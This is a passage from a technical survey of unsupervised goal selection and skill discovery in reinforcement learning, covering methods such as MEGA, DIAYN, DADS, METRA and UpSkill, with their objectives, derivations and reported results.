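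Even a state that has occurred may be impossible to reproduce. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among fish, and an image from an earlier moment shows fish positions that the player cannot bring back. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) introduced DISCERN, an agent that keeps 1,024 past images and draws goals evenly from them. In the simpler version, each new image has a one in a thousand chance of replacing a random old one. A "diverse" version is more likely to discard images that resemble the rest of the collection. DISCERN handles goals it can't fully reproduce through its reward, which depends on a second network. After each attempt, this network sees the final image and has to pick the true goal out of five candidates. The agent can't arrange the fish to match the goal, so the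 network learns to rely on the submarine instead.

The trained agent matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish. On a cart with a hinged pole, it matched the cart's position but not the pole's angle. Ignoring the fish is sensible, but failing to match the pole's angle is a problem for a user who wants the pole upright. Warde-Farley and colleagues call their way of selecting goals naive because it doesn't account for the agent's current skill.

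MEGA, a method from Pitis and colleagues, has the agent practise goals at the edge of what it has achieved. It chooses a past achievement from the region with the lowest estimated density, and random movements around that point sometimes lead somewhere new. In the three-place example, MEGA would choose room B every time until B was no longer the rarest, whereas Skew-Fit at α = −1 would choose it a third of the time. However, the agent may have reached a rare outcome by luck. If it cannot repeat that outcome, the outcome stays rare, and a rule based only on rarity would keep selecting it.

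If a user already has certain goals in mind, a variant called OMEGA phases them in. It measures the KL divergence D of the desired goals from those achieved so far, and pursues a desired goal with probability

$$\frac{1}{\max(D-3,\;1)}$$

As long as some desired goals lie entirely outside the agent's experience, D is infinite and the probability is zero. The probability is one half at D = 5 and 1 when D is 4 or less. Pitis and colleagues report that, on long mazes and block stacking, their approach needed less than a tenth as much experience as the best earlier methods.

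LEXA, from *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), searches for goals beyond the states already in memory. One policy, the explorer, plans inside a learned model of the environment to reach states that should provide a lot of new information. Another, the achiever, learns to reach the images that the explorer finds. The explorer's plans may include impossible states, but the achiever's practice goals are images the agent has actually seen. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) points out that LEXA picks these goals at random, and replaces them with goals optimised for the exploration they lead to.

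An agent can also choose goals by difficulty rather than rarity, as in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017). The agent attempts a batch of goals and labels a goal suitable if it reaches it between 10% and 90% of the time. A generator network learns to propose more goals like these, while a second network learns to tell suitable goals from unsuitable ones and from the generator's proposals. A third of the practice goals come from earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget them. Impossible goals and goals that are too hard for now both have a success rate of zero, so the generator learns to avoid them, but the ones that are too hard can become suitable once the agent has mastered nearby goals.

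Florensa and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that could move only within a thin slice of its space. In six dimensions, the slice made up about 0.02% of the volume. An agent that drew goals evenly from the whole space learned poorly as the number of dimensions grew, while the performance of the agent with generated goals fell much less. However, if a door opens half the time whatever the robot does, the success rate stays at 50% and the rule always counts opening the door as a suitable goal. Florensa and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that some policy reaches every feasible goal reliably.

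An agent can deal with the unreliable door by measuring its *learning progress*. Baranes and Oudeyer's method SAGG-RIAC favours goals on which the agent is improving, much as the AIBO robot on its playmat favoured actions that improved its predictions. The agent makes no progress on a door that opens at random, or on a goal that is impossible or already mastered, so the method favours none of them. But the agent has to estimate progress from noisy successes and failures in each region of the goal space. When Florensa and colleagues adapted SAGG-RIAC to their ant, the ant learned more slowly than it did with generated goals. The method kept subdividing the space and increasingly sampled areas it had already divided finely, which slowed its expansion into new ones. The comparison isn't conclusive, because they were adapting a rival to their own method.

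### Exploration from a single distant goal

These methods all give the agent goals within or near its current reach. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found that an agent can sometimes do without them. They changed contrastive reinforcement learning only by having the agent pursue the same hard goal whenever it collected data. A person specified this goal with a single observation. They still trained the policy on many different goals, taken from states in the agent's experience.

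The single-goal agent was tested on four simulated tasks: putting a lid on a box, moving a block into a bin, inserting a peg into a hole and getting through a spiral maze. Random actions never solved any of them in at least 400,000 attempts per task. The agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. On the three robot-arm tasks, it learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object and finally to pick it up, although nobody had set these as intermediate goals. It had a higher success rate than the same algorithm given a human-designed mix of easy, medium and hard goals.

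Liu and colleagues could not explain why this worked, but they ruled out some possibilities. Training the policy only on the hard goal made it worse, so the agent was not simply specialising in that goal. Other learning algorithms mostly failed with the single goal, as did contrastive learning when one combined network replaced the inner product of two vectors in the critic. This suggested that the vectors drove the exploration.

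Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, propose a mechanism. Let φ(s, a) be the vector for a state and action, and ψ(g) the vector for a goal. Suppose that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average vector of the states that follow. The critic's score for an action is then

$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)=\mathbb{E}_{s_f\mid s,a}\left[\psi(s_f)^{\top}\psi(g)\right]$$

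where $s_f$ is a random future state. In other words, the agent behaves as if it earned a reward for visiting states whose vectors resemble the goal's.

Before training, all the vectors are nearly identical, so every state resembles the goal. Say the robot is looking for room D and visits room A. Contrastive training has to distinguish the states the robot has visited from one another, and the part their vectors share doesn't help with this. Because the vectors have a fixed length, training removes the shared part, including the resemblance to the goal. Room A then no longer resembles the goal, but unvisited rooms still do, so the robot goes to them next. Once it finds D, the states on the way there become positive examples for D. Training moves their vectors closer to D's, so the robot can follow the same path again.

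Bastankhah and colleagues checked this in a version that stored a vector for each state in a table instead of using neural networks. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the states that the agent visited most became less similar to the goal until it first solved the puzzle, and more similar afterwards. When they replaced the vectors with a separate number for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. They conclude that the exploration comes from *low-rank* representations, which describe the similarities between states with a few numbers per state, so that changing one vector changes many similarities. They also gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal, and the agent often made a detour through that patch even when it went on to reach the real goal. Reversing the goal's vector made the agent avoid a room, which they suggest could serve as a safety measure.

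These interventions are good evidence that similarity steers the agent, but the theory behind them is less complete. The version without neural networks used an exact model of where each action would lead. The proof that visited states lose their appeal requires vectors of fixed length, but Liu and colleagues did not fix the lengths. Bastankhah and colleagues have no general guarantee of how quickly the agent will find its goal.

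Single-goal training also solves a narrower problem than Skew-Fit, because a person still has to supply the goal. Exploration slows down once the agent can reach that goal, even if much of the environment remains unexplored. Setting a goal the agent can never reach might keep it exploring, but the evidence is mixed. When Liu and colleagues set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed towards it, got stuck and left many states unexplored. When Bastankhah and colleagues used a random vector as the goal in their simplified four-room world, the agent made its way through all the rooms. A likely reason is that a neural network treats places near an impossible location as similar to it, so the agent remains drawn to them, whereas a random vector has no such nearby places.

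## What does maximising mutual information between latent goals and outcomes reward?

A goal-reaching agent receives a state as its target. Under Levine's second objective, the agent instead receives an arbitrary code, the latent goal z, and training determines what each code means. For example, a robot might receive a number from 1 to 4 and act, after which an observer has to work out the number from the outcome alone. If the robot goes to A on 1, B on 2, C on 3 and D on 4, the observer is always right, and the outcome provides 2 bits of information about the number. If the robot always goes to A, the outcome provides no information and the observer can only guess.

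The objective therefore rewards outcomes that differ between codes and stay predictable within each code, regardless of which outcomes they are. Its value stays the same if codes 1 and 3 swap meanings, or if four corners of the hall replace the four rooms, as long as the observer can still tell the outcomes apart.

### From actions to skills

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of control based on the same idea, in which the message is a sequence of actions. They called it *empowerment*. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

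$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{\omega}\; I(A;S'\mid s)$$

where A is a sequence of K actions starting from state s, S′ is the state they lead to, and ω is the distribution from which the agent draws the sequences. Information theorists call such a maximum a *channel capacity*, the most information that a noisy line can carry. With K = 1, the robot in the hall can stay or enter any of four rooms, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits. If somebody locked it in, its empowerment would be 0. An agent that seeks high empowerment moves to places from which it can reliably reach many others, a preference that carries risks when it shares those places with people.

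A fixed sequence of actions takes no account of what happens along the way, as a grid world in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) illustrates. On half the squares only left and right are safe, and on the other half only up and down. A wrong move drops the agent into a trap. Since moves sometimes fail, an agent following a fixed sequence soon loses track of which kind of square it is on. Empowerment measured over action sequences is therefore low in this area and higher in a dull corridor beside it. An agent that checks its square before each step can still cross the area safely.

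Gregor and colleagues therefore replaced fixed action sequences with skills, which respond to the current state. In a noisy 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, an agent using fixed sequences could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 states, while an agent using skills could reach 45.9. These figures are e raised to the mutual information in nats, which gives the equivalent number of distinguishable outcomes.

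Using skills also lets the agent optimise where each code leads, because training changes the policy. The codes can therefore remain equally likely. With action sequences, the environment fixes where each sequence leads, so the agent can only choose how often to use each one.

### The variational bound

To train a policy on this objective, the agent needs a way to compute it. The definition of mutual information gives

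$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)=H(Z)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid s)\right]$$

The designer chooses the distribution of codes, so H(Z) is known. The true probability of each code given the outcome, p(z | s), is hard to compute because it depends on how often every skill leads to s. The standard exact method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, works by enumeration, and Mohamed and Rezende point out that the computation it requires grows exponentially.

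They instead use a bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov derived. A learned model, the discriminator, supplies a guess q(z | s). For any such guess,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid s)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z\mid s)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D\bigl(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\right]$$

The KL divergence at the end is never negative, so leaving it out can only lower the total. Since H(Z) is the average of −log p(z), this gives

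$$I(S;Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\right]$$

The bound is exact when the discriminator's probabilities are correct. Suppose each of four codes leads to its own room, so the true mutual information is 2 bits, but the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 0.8. The bound is then 2 + log₂ 0.8, or about 1.68 bits.

Training repeats four steps.

1. The agent draws a code z, usually with equal probabilities, and keeps it for the whole episode.
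2. It runs the policy π(a | s, z), which takes the code as an extra input, and records the outcome.
3. The discriminator learns to predict z from the outcome. This is ordinary classification, because the agent knows which code it drew.
4. The policy receives the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z), and any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

The discriminator and the policy both raise the same bound. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with training two networks against each other, which is often unstable.

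With four equally likely skills, −log p(z) is log 4, or about 1.39 nats, and the reward depends on how much probability the discriminator gives to the correct code:

| Probability of the correct code | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.39 |
| 0.70 | 1.03 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −1.61 |

The reward is zero when the discriminator can only guess, and the penalty for a confident mistake is larger than the greatest possible reward for a correct answer. The agent risks this penalty whenever it enters a new state, because the discriminator has not yet learned which skill leads there. Gregor and colleagues found that this discouraged exploration. The reward also stops rising once the discriminator identifies the skill with certainty, which is one reason the agent may learn skills that involve little movement.

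Eysenbach and colleagues include −log p(z), although it is the same for every skill here, to encourage the agent to stay alive. Without it, the reward would be log q(z | s), which is never positive, so an agent that could end its episode early would do so to stop losing reward. Adding the constant makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance.

### Guessing the code or predicting the outcome

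This bound starts from the *reverse form*, H(Z) − H(Z | S), which measures how well an observer can infer the code from the outcome. The *forward form*, H(S) − H(S | Z), measures how much knowing the code helps predict the outcome. Both equal the mutual information, but they require different estimates.

In the reverse form, the discriminator only has to choose among the codes, even if the outcome is a camera image. Gregor and colleagues prefer this form because it avoids estimating the overall distribution of outcomes. However, the agent learns a set of skills without learning a model of the outcomes they lead to.

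The forward form supplies such a model. A network learns q(s | z), the probability of each outcome under a given code. Its errors can only make H(S | Z) look too large, so these errors alone can only lower the estimate of mutual information. To estimate H(S), the agent also needs a model of the probability of each outcome across all codes. Errors in that model make H(S) look too large, so the difference H(S) − H(S | Z) may overstate the mutual information.

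Gregor and colleagues' method, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), and three successors apply these forms to different outcomes:

| Method | Outcome | Form |
|---|---|---|
| VIC (2016) | Final state, given the starting state | Reverse |
| DIAYN (2018) | Each visited state | Reverse, plus a bonus for random actions |
| VALOR (2018) | Trajectory, without the actions | Reverse |
| DADS (2019) | Next state, given the current state | Forward |

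### Variational Intrinsic Control

VIC rewards the agent at the end of a run, according to how well the discriminator can infer the code from the final state. In a small grid world with 30 codes, the agent learned to go to different places for different codes. Training worked with a simple linear model, but with neural networks it failed unless Gregor and colleagues held the reward fixed for a while as the policy learned.

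Another version, which *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) calls implicit VIC, has no separate codes. The trajectory itself is the message, and a network predicts the agent's actions from where the agent ended up. In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, this agent reached 6.0 nats, equivalent to about 403 states.

Another test used pictures of two handwritten digits. The agent could raise or lower either digit by one, but the environment then picked a random picture of the new digit. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of pictures, but the agent could choose only among 100 pairs of digits. It reached 4.6 nats of mutual information, equivalent to about 99.5 outcomes. Random variation in the handwriting carried no information about the agent's goal, so the objective did not reward it.

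### DIAYN

Eysenbach and colleagues' method, DIAYN, applies the discriminator to every state the agent visits, which provides a reward at each step instead of only at the end. Its full objective is

$$H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)+H(A\mid S,Z)$$

The last term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can. A skill that stays close to the states another skill visits could enter them through a random action and become hard to recognise, so this term pushes skills apart. The discriminator doesn't receive the actions, because an outside observer could not see some of them, such as how hard a robot arm grips a cup that does not move.

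DIAYN also keeps all codes equally likely. VIC lets the agent learn how often to use each one, but Eysenbach and colleagues found that the agent then picks its most distinctive skills more and more often, so only those improve. With 50 codes, learning the probabilities reduced the effective number of skills about tenfold. *IR-VIC* (2019) also keeps the probabilities fixed, and *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) reports that methods with fixed, equal probabilities have worked relatively well on difficult continuous-control tasks.

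The main tests used simulated bodies. The "half-cheetah", a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards, flip and fall over. The "hopper", a single leg, learned to balance, hop and dive. Eysenbach and colleagues then scored every skill on the standard task of moving forward, which was not used in training. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for ordinary algorithms trained on the task, but some of these skills just stood still for the whole episode. The four-legged ant learned to walk in arcs but never in a straight line. None of its skills scored above 1,000, which is roughly the score for doing nothing.

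The skills did make later learning faster. On all three bodies, an agent that started from its best DIAYN skill learned the standard task in fewer steps than one that started from scratch, averaged over five runs. This comparison doesn't count the steps spent learning the skills. In another test, a second policy chose a new skill every 100 steps to take the ant through five waypoints, and it outperformed agents that learned the task directly. It did better still when the discriminator received only the position of the ant's centre of mass, which a person had picked as the outcome that would matter.

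### VALOR

DIAYN's discriminator receives only single states, so it cannot distinguish the two coin-flipping behaviours described earlier, choosing a room once and choosing again at every step. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with VALOR, whose discriminator receives the changes between 11 observations spaced evenly along the trajectory. This was meant to encourage behaviours such as moving in a circle instead of going to a particular place. VALOR's discriminator does not receive the actions, because the agent could otherwise signal its code through actions that have no effect on the environment.

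Large numbers of codes are hard to learn at once, so Achiam and colleagues start with a few and increase the number from K to about 1.5K + 1 whenever the discriminator gives the correct code a probability of roughly 0.86. Starting from 8 codes, the agent would move to 13, 20, 31 and then 47. In simple environments, this let a single agent learn hundreds of skills that the discriminator could distinguish, although they may only have been finer divisions of the same behaviour.

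With 64 codes, VALOR, VIC and DIAYN produced broadly similar movements in the standard simulated bodies. DIAYN learned faster because it received rewards more often, but it was more likely to settle into fixed poses. A simulated hand learned to point and to bring its thumb and forefinger together. A more complex humanoid, the "toddler", had learned only 40 behaviours after 15,000 rounds of training, and they looked extremely unnatural. Achiam and colleagues attribute this to the objective, because natural movements are a tiny share of what such a body can do and the reward does not favour them.

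### DADS

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, used the forward form to obtain skills that are easy to plan with. Their method, DADS, trains a *skill-dynamics* model q(s′ | s, z), which predicts the next state s′ from the current state and the code. The policy's reward is

$$r=\log\frac{q(s'\mid s,z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}q(s'\mid s,z_i)}$$

where the codes z₁ to z_L are random draws. The reward is high if the model expected this step under the agent's own code but not under most others. Suppose that in the hall each of four codes has its own room, which the model predicts with probability 0.97, giving 0.01 to each of the other rooms. If the denominator averages over all four codes, it is 0.25, so entering the right room earns log 3.88, or about 1.36 nats.

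The denominator treats all codes as equally likely in the current state. This is reasonable in the hall, where every skill begins. But if only skill 4 ever enters room D, being there already reveals the code. The exact objective would then give no reward for the next step, whereas this approximation can still reward the agent for moving differently from how the model predicts the other skills would move there.

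DADS rewards predictable movement, so the half-cheetah learned to run without flipping, because landings after a flip were hard to predict. The ant's skills also varied much less from run to run than those learned with DIAYN. To reach a new goal, a planner tries out sequences of skills in the skill-dynamics model, runs the first skill of the best sequence and then plans again. With no further training, this planner brought the ant closer to its goals than a standard method that learns a model of individual actions, even when that method had trained on the same goal.

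Sharma and colleagues also compared DADS with a goal-conditioned policy trained on goals up to 10 metres away along each axis. The two performed about equally well within this range. Beyond it, the goal-conditioned policy suddenly became much worse, while DADS declined gradually. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, the goal-conditioned policy failed, but DADS still reached goals up to about 20 metres away. In a separate test, a second policy learned to combine DADS's skills to reach a goal but could not do the same with DIAYN's.

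These are good results for skills learned without a task, but Sharma and colleagues had set the ant's horizontal position as the outcome for both DADS and DIAYN, and the tests then required the ant to change its position. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a later version of DADS that makes better use of old data, and tests it on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot.

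### UpSkill and language models

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the objective to language models. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often makes a model's attempts more alike, so several attempts may fail in the same way. UpSkill puts a strategy number from 1 to 5 in front of the problem and trains the model to answer differently for each number. The number is the latent goal and the answer is the outcome.

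The usual score for repeated attempts is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds 50% of the time, pass@2 is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, the average success rate is still 50%, but trying each strategy once raises pass@2 to 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91.

A language model assigns a probability to every token, so UpSkill can use the forward form without a discriminator. Its reward for an answer $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ to problem x is

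$$r=\sum_{t}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{z'=1}^{5}p(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Training adds this to a reward for correct answers. Shah and colleagues treat the sum as an estimate of mutual information, but it can be far too high, for the same reason as in DADS. The denominator gives all five strategies equal weight at every token, even after the earlier text has revealed which one is in use. Five codes can carry at most log 5, or about 1.61 nats, whereas strategies that differ at every token could earn 1.61 nats for each one.

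Shah and colleagues also prove a link between mutual information and pass@k. Let $P_B$ be the original model's pass@k, $P_M$ the score from trying each of k strategies once, and I the mutual information between strategy and answer. Then

$$1-e^{-C_1\eta^2 I^2}\;\le\;\frac{P_M-P_B}{1-P_B}\;\le\;1-e^{-C_2 I}$$

The middle term is the share of the original failures that the strategies eliminate. C₁ depends on k, and C₂ also depends on the success rate of the best strategy. The proof assumes that the strategies, averaged together, behave exactly like the original model. It also assumes that any difference between a strategy's answers and the original model's changes the chance of success by at least η times the size of that difference. The result depends heavily on this second assumption, which excludes strategies that differ only in wording. Shah and colleagues observed that differences between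 tokens tend to reflect formatting or paraphrasing. They tried a reward based on meaning instead, but it didn't improve the results.

Shah and colleagues first tested UpSkill on a small model that receives three digits and has to combine two of them to make the third. From 2, 3 and 5, it could write 2 + 3. Ordinary training reached 79.3% whether the model had one attempt or five, because all five strategies had converged. With UpSkill, success with five attempts rose to 89.7%, but success with one fell to 39.0%. A simpler method, which penalised the model for moving away from its starting point and left out the information reward, did better on both measures. One such run reached 94.0% with five attempts and 90.8% with one. The information reward did help a weaker starting model, by about 3% on average when its settings were well chosen.

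The main tests used GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems in words, with 2,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. The changes in pass@5 from each model's original score, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Correctness reward only | With the information reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +5.2 | −9.8 |

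Qwen gained 5.2 points from the information reward alone, with no correct answers to learn from, although this required stopping training early. Adding the information reward to the correctness reward gained Llama only 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. Shah and colleagues suggest that the third model did badly because it is smaller and had already undergone heavy training. For the two larger models, their main comparison includes only runs in which accuracy improved during training and the information reward, if used, rose well above zero. This excludes failed runs, which matter to anyone deciding whether to use the method. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the information reward brought no improvement and left Llama well below its original score.

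## Why do mutual-information skills often stay small, and what has been tried against it?

A robot arm with four codes could use each code to move one joint to a different position, a millimetre from the next. If the sensors can tell these positions apart, the discriminator always identifies the right code and the mutual information is 2 bits. A second robot that uses its four codes to cross a hall to four different walls also has a mutual information of 2 bits. Four codes can't carry more than that, so moving the arm further would not increase its mutual information.

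Mutual information depends only on probabilities, not distances. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) point out in *METRA* that stretching every movement a thousandfold would leave it unchanged. Noise forces some separation, because an arm that wobbles by several millimetres has to move its four positions further apart. But once the discriminator stops making mistakes, the objective gives no reason to separate them further.

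Campos and colleagues (2020) identified the low reward for new states, which Gregor and colleagues had also noticed, as another cause. A skill that reaches a new state loses reward until the discriminator learns to recognise that state, even if the state would soon become as recognisable as the familiar ones.

### Exploring first, or paying for distance

Campos and colleagues' remedy, EDL (Explore, Discover and Learn), separates exploration from skill learning. An exploration method first collects states from across the environment. A model then divides these states among the codes, and a policy learns to reach the states assigned to each code. Distant states already have a code before the policy starts training, so the policy is rewarded for reaching them. But the skills can reach only as far as the exploration did. Park and colleagues doubt that this approach scales, because a body with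 many joints has far more possible poses than any exploration method could cover.

LSD (Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, 2022) changes the reward instead. A neural network φ turns each state into a short vector, and the agent earns reward for moving this vector in the direction given by the code z. LSD constrains φ so that the distance between two vectors is never greater than the straight-line distance between the original states. Moving a millimetre can therefore earn only a tiny reward, while crossing the hall can earn a large one.

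Straight-line distance has the same drawbacks here as it had as a goal-reaching reward, such as adding centimetres to degrees. CSD (Controllability-aware Skill Discovery, 2023) rescales it so that changes the agent finds hard to produce count for more. Neither distance suits camera images, because a flickering lamp can change thousands of pixels while a robot walking across a plain floor may change only a few. In Park and colleagues' tests, LSD learned to move simulated bodies around from joint angles and positions, but not from images.

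### Deriving METRA's reward

METRA (Metric-Aware Abstraction) measures how far apart two states are by their *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. This distance doesn't depend on whether the agent sees joint angles or pixels.

METRA's objective is the *Wasserstein dependency measure*. Like mutual information, it compares the joint distribution of states and codes with the product of their marginals, but it uses the *Wasserstein distance* instead of the KL divergence. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

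Suppose each of four equally likely codes leads to its own final state, and any two of these states are a distance D apart. If the final state were independent of the code, each code would lead to all four states with equal probability. Turning the actual distribution into this independent one, with the codes held fixed, requires moving three quarters of the probability a distance D, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.75D. That is 0.75 millimetres if D is 1 millimetre and 3 metres if D is 4 metres, but the mutual information is 2 bits in both cases.

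Searching over all ways of moving probability would be impractical, but a standard theorem gives an equivalent form:

$$I_W(S;Z)=\sup_f\;\bigl(\bar f_{\text{joint}}-\bar f_{\text{indep}}\bigr)$$

Here f(s, z) is a score that can differ between two inputs by at most the distance between them. The first term is its average over states paired with the codes that led to them, and the second is its average over randomly paired states and codes. Park and colleagues turn this into a reward in four steps.

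1. They write the score as an inner product, f(s, z) = φ(s)·ψ(z), and limit how fast φ and ψ can each change. This isn't strictly equivalent to limiting f, but it is easier to compute.
2. They consider only the last state of the run, $s_T$, and set ψ(z) = z.
3. They choose codes that average to zero. The second term then disappears, which leaves the average of φ(s_T)·z.
4. They write φ(s_T) as φ(s_0) plus all the changes along the way. The starting state doesn't depend on the code, so φ(s_0)·z averages to zero.

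The objective is now a sum over steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\bigr)\cdot z\right]$$

and each term can serve as the reward for one step:

$$r=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))\cdot z$$

Suppose the code points east, z = (1, 0), and φ has learned the robot's position on the floor. A step of length 1 to the east earns 1, a step north earns 0 and a step west earns −1. Rocking back and forth earns a total of 0, so the robot has to keep moving east to earn more.

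Without a limit on φ, the network could raise the reward by multiplying all its outputs by a thousand while the robot did nothing new. METRA therefore requires

$$\|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|\le 1$$

for every pair of adjacent states, meaning states one step apart. This is enough to control distances everywhere. If the shortest route between two states takes k steps, φ changes by at most 1 on each step and so by at most k in total. Distance on the map can never exceed temporal distance. A skill that shifts a joint in one step can therefore earn at most 1 over the whole run, while a skill that takes the robot to a wall 50 steps away can earn up to 50.

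During training, the agent draws a code, records a run, and updates φ to increase the same reward, with a penalty for breaking the limit. An ordinary off-policy algorithm then trains the policy.

Because φ outputs only a few numbers, it must leave out most of the state, and the objective favours keeping whatever takes longest to change. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions of greatest variation, and prove that the two coincide in a simplified case. With two numbers, φ captured the simulated ant's horizontal position but not its leg poses.

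Distances on the map also have to be the same in both directions. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 100 steps to climb back, the smaller number sets the limit, so the map can place the top and bottom no more than 1 apart. Park and colleagues say this did little harm in their tests, where most movements were about as easy to reverse as to make.

### How METRA performed

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. The ant and the half-cheetah received numerical states, while a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received 64-by-64-pixel images. For the walking bodies, the main score for skills was the number of one-unit squares of floor reached in 48 runs with random codes. For the half-cheetah, it was the number of one-unit stretches of track. They trained each method eight times.

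METRA covered the most ground in most environments. It was the only method that learned from images to move the four-legged robot and the humanoid around. In a further test on five tasks, a second policy chose a new skill every 25 or 50 steps, and METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results.

The map also lets the agent reach goals without further training. To get from s to g, it uses the direction between them as its code:

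$$z=\frac{\phi(g)-\phi(s)}{\|\phi(g)-\phi(s)\|}$$

With this rule, METRA beat LEXA, DIAYN and LSD on all five goal-reaching tests, even though LEXA trains a separate policy for reaching goals.

These results show that METRA's skills don't stay small. However, a score based on floor squares rewards travel, which temporal distance also favours in these bodies. The image tests used a floor whose colour changed with position, so the agent could see where it was. On a plain floor, two distant places could produce the same image, and φ would give both the same output.

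### Does mutual information explain METRA's success?

*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that METRA's success doesn't require Wasserstein distances. ("MISL" stands for mutual information skill learning.) The argument treats training φ and training the policy separately.

For φ, they start from a known lower bound on the mutual information between the code and a transition from s to s′. Write Δφ for φ(s′) − φ(s), and let z′ be a random code:

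$$I(S,S';Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\cdot z]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{z'}\,e^{\Delta\phi\cdot z'}\right]$$

The first term is METRA's objective. The second penalises a transition for matching random codes. If codes are directions in d dimensions, this penalty is roughly ‖Δφ‖²/(2d), so it limits step length much as METRA's constraint does. The approximation is good at the lengths that matter. For d = 2 and a step of length 1, the exact penalty is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25.

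This argument treats METRA's constraint as a limit on the average step, since the algorithm applies one penalty weight to all pairs of states. After 20 million steps of training on the ant, the squared step length averaged 0.9884 over 10,000 transitions. Individual values varied, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that METRA does not enforce its limit for every pair. But they leave out a cap in METRA's penalty on the grounds that its value, 0.001, is small. The cap limits how much short steps can offset overlong ones, and a smaller cap allows less offsetting. METRA's published constraint is therefore closer to a limit on every pair than their version suggests.

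Zheng and colleagues trained METRA's state representation φ with a mutual information bound instead of the Wasserstein objective, and the simulated ant covered as much ground as before. This is good evidence that φ doesn't need that objective.

The argument is weaker for the policy, because METRA rewards it with only the first term of the bound. Including the second term would make longer steps less worthwhile. In two dimensions, steps of length 1, 2 and 4 in the right direction would earn about 0.76, 1.18 and 1.58, whereas METRA's reward gives 1, 2 and 4. Zheng and colleagues call the missing term "anti-exploration". They show that, without it, the policy maximises a lower bound on a difference between two mutual informations:

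$$I(S,S';Z)-I(S,S';\Delta\phi)$$

The subtracted quantity measures how much Δφ reveals about the transition. Such objectives are called *information bottlenecks* because they favour information about one thing while limiting information about another.

Their method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains φ directly on the mutual information bound, with the second term multiplied by 5, and trains the policy with METRA's reward. CSF also predicts the total future change in φ as a vector and chooses actions that make this vector point along z. This prediction extends Dayan's successor representation. CSF removes three of METRA's settings and adds one.

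Zheng and colleagues tested CSF on METRA's five environments and a second robot-arm environment, with ten training runs in each. Overall, CSF performed about as well as METRA, though it is simpler. It covered much more than METRA in the new environment, less with the four-legged robot, and about as much as the best earlier methods in the other four. It was better than METRA at reaching goals with the ant, but somewhat worse with the four-legged robot, the humanoid and the kitchen arm.

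But two of the control experiments on CSF support the original criticism. With the second term back in the policy's reward, the policy maximised the mutual information bound itself, and CSF failed to discover skills. CSF also did very badly when other scoring functions replaced the inner product of Δφ and z. True mutual information doesn't depend on the function used to estimate it. If only one function works, its geometry must contribute something that mutual information alone does not, and this function gives more reward for a longer move in the right direction.

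The reply therefore explains how φ can learn and shows that information theory can describe the whole method. But it doesn't show that making skills recognisable is a sufficient objective on its own. Zheng and colleagues themselves write that maximising mutual information alone may not be enough to produce diverse skills.

### Bodies with many joints

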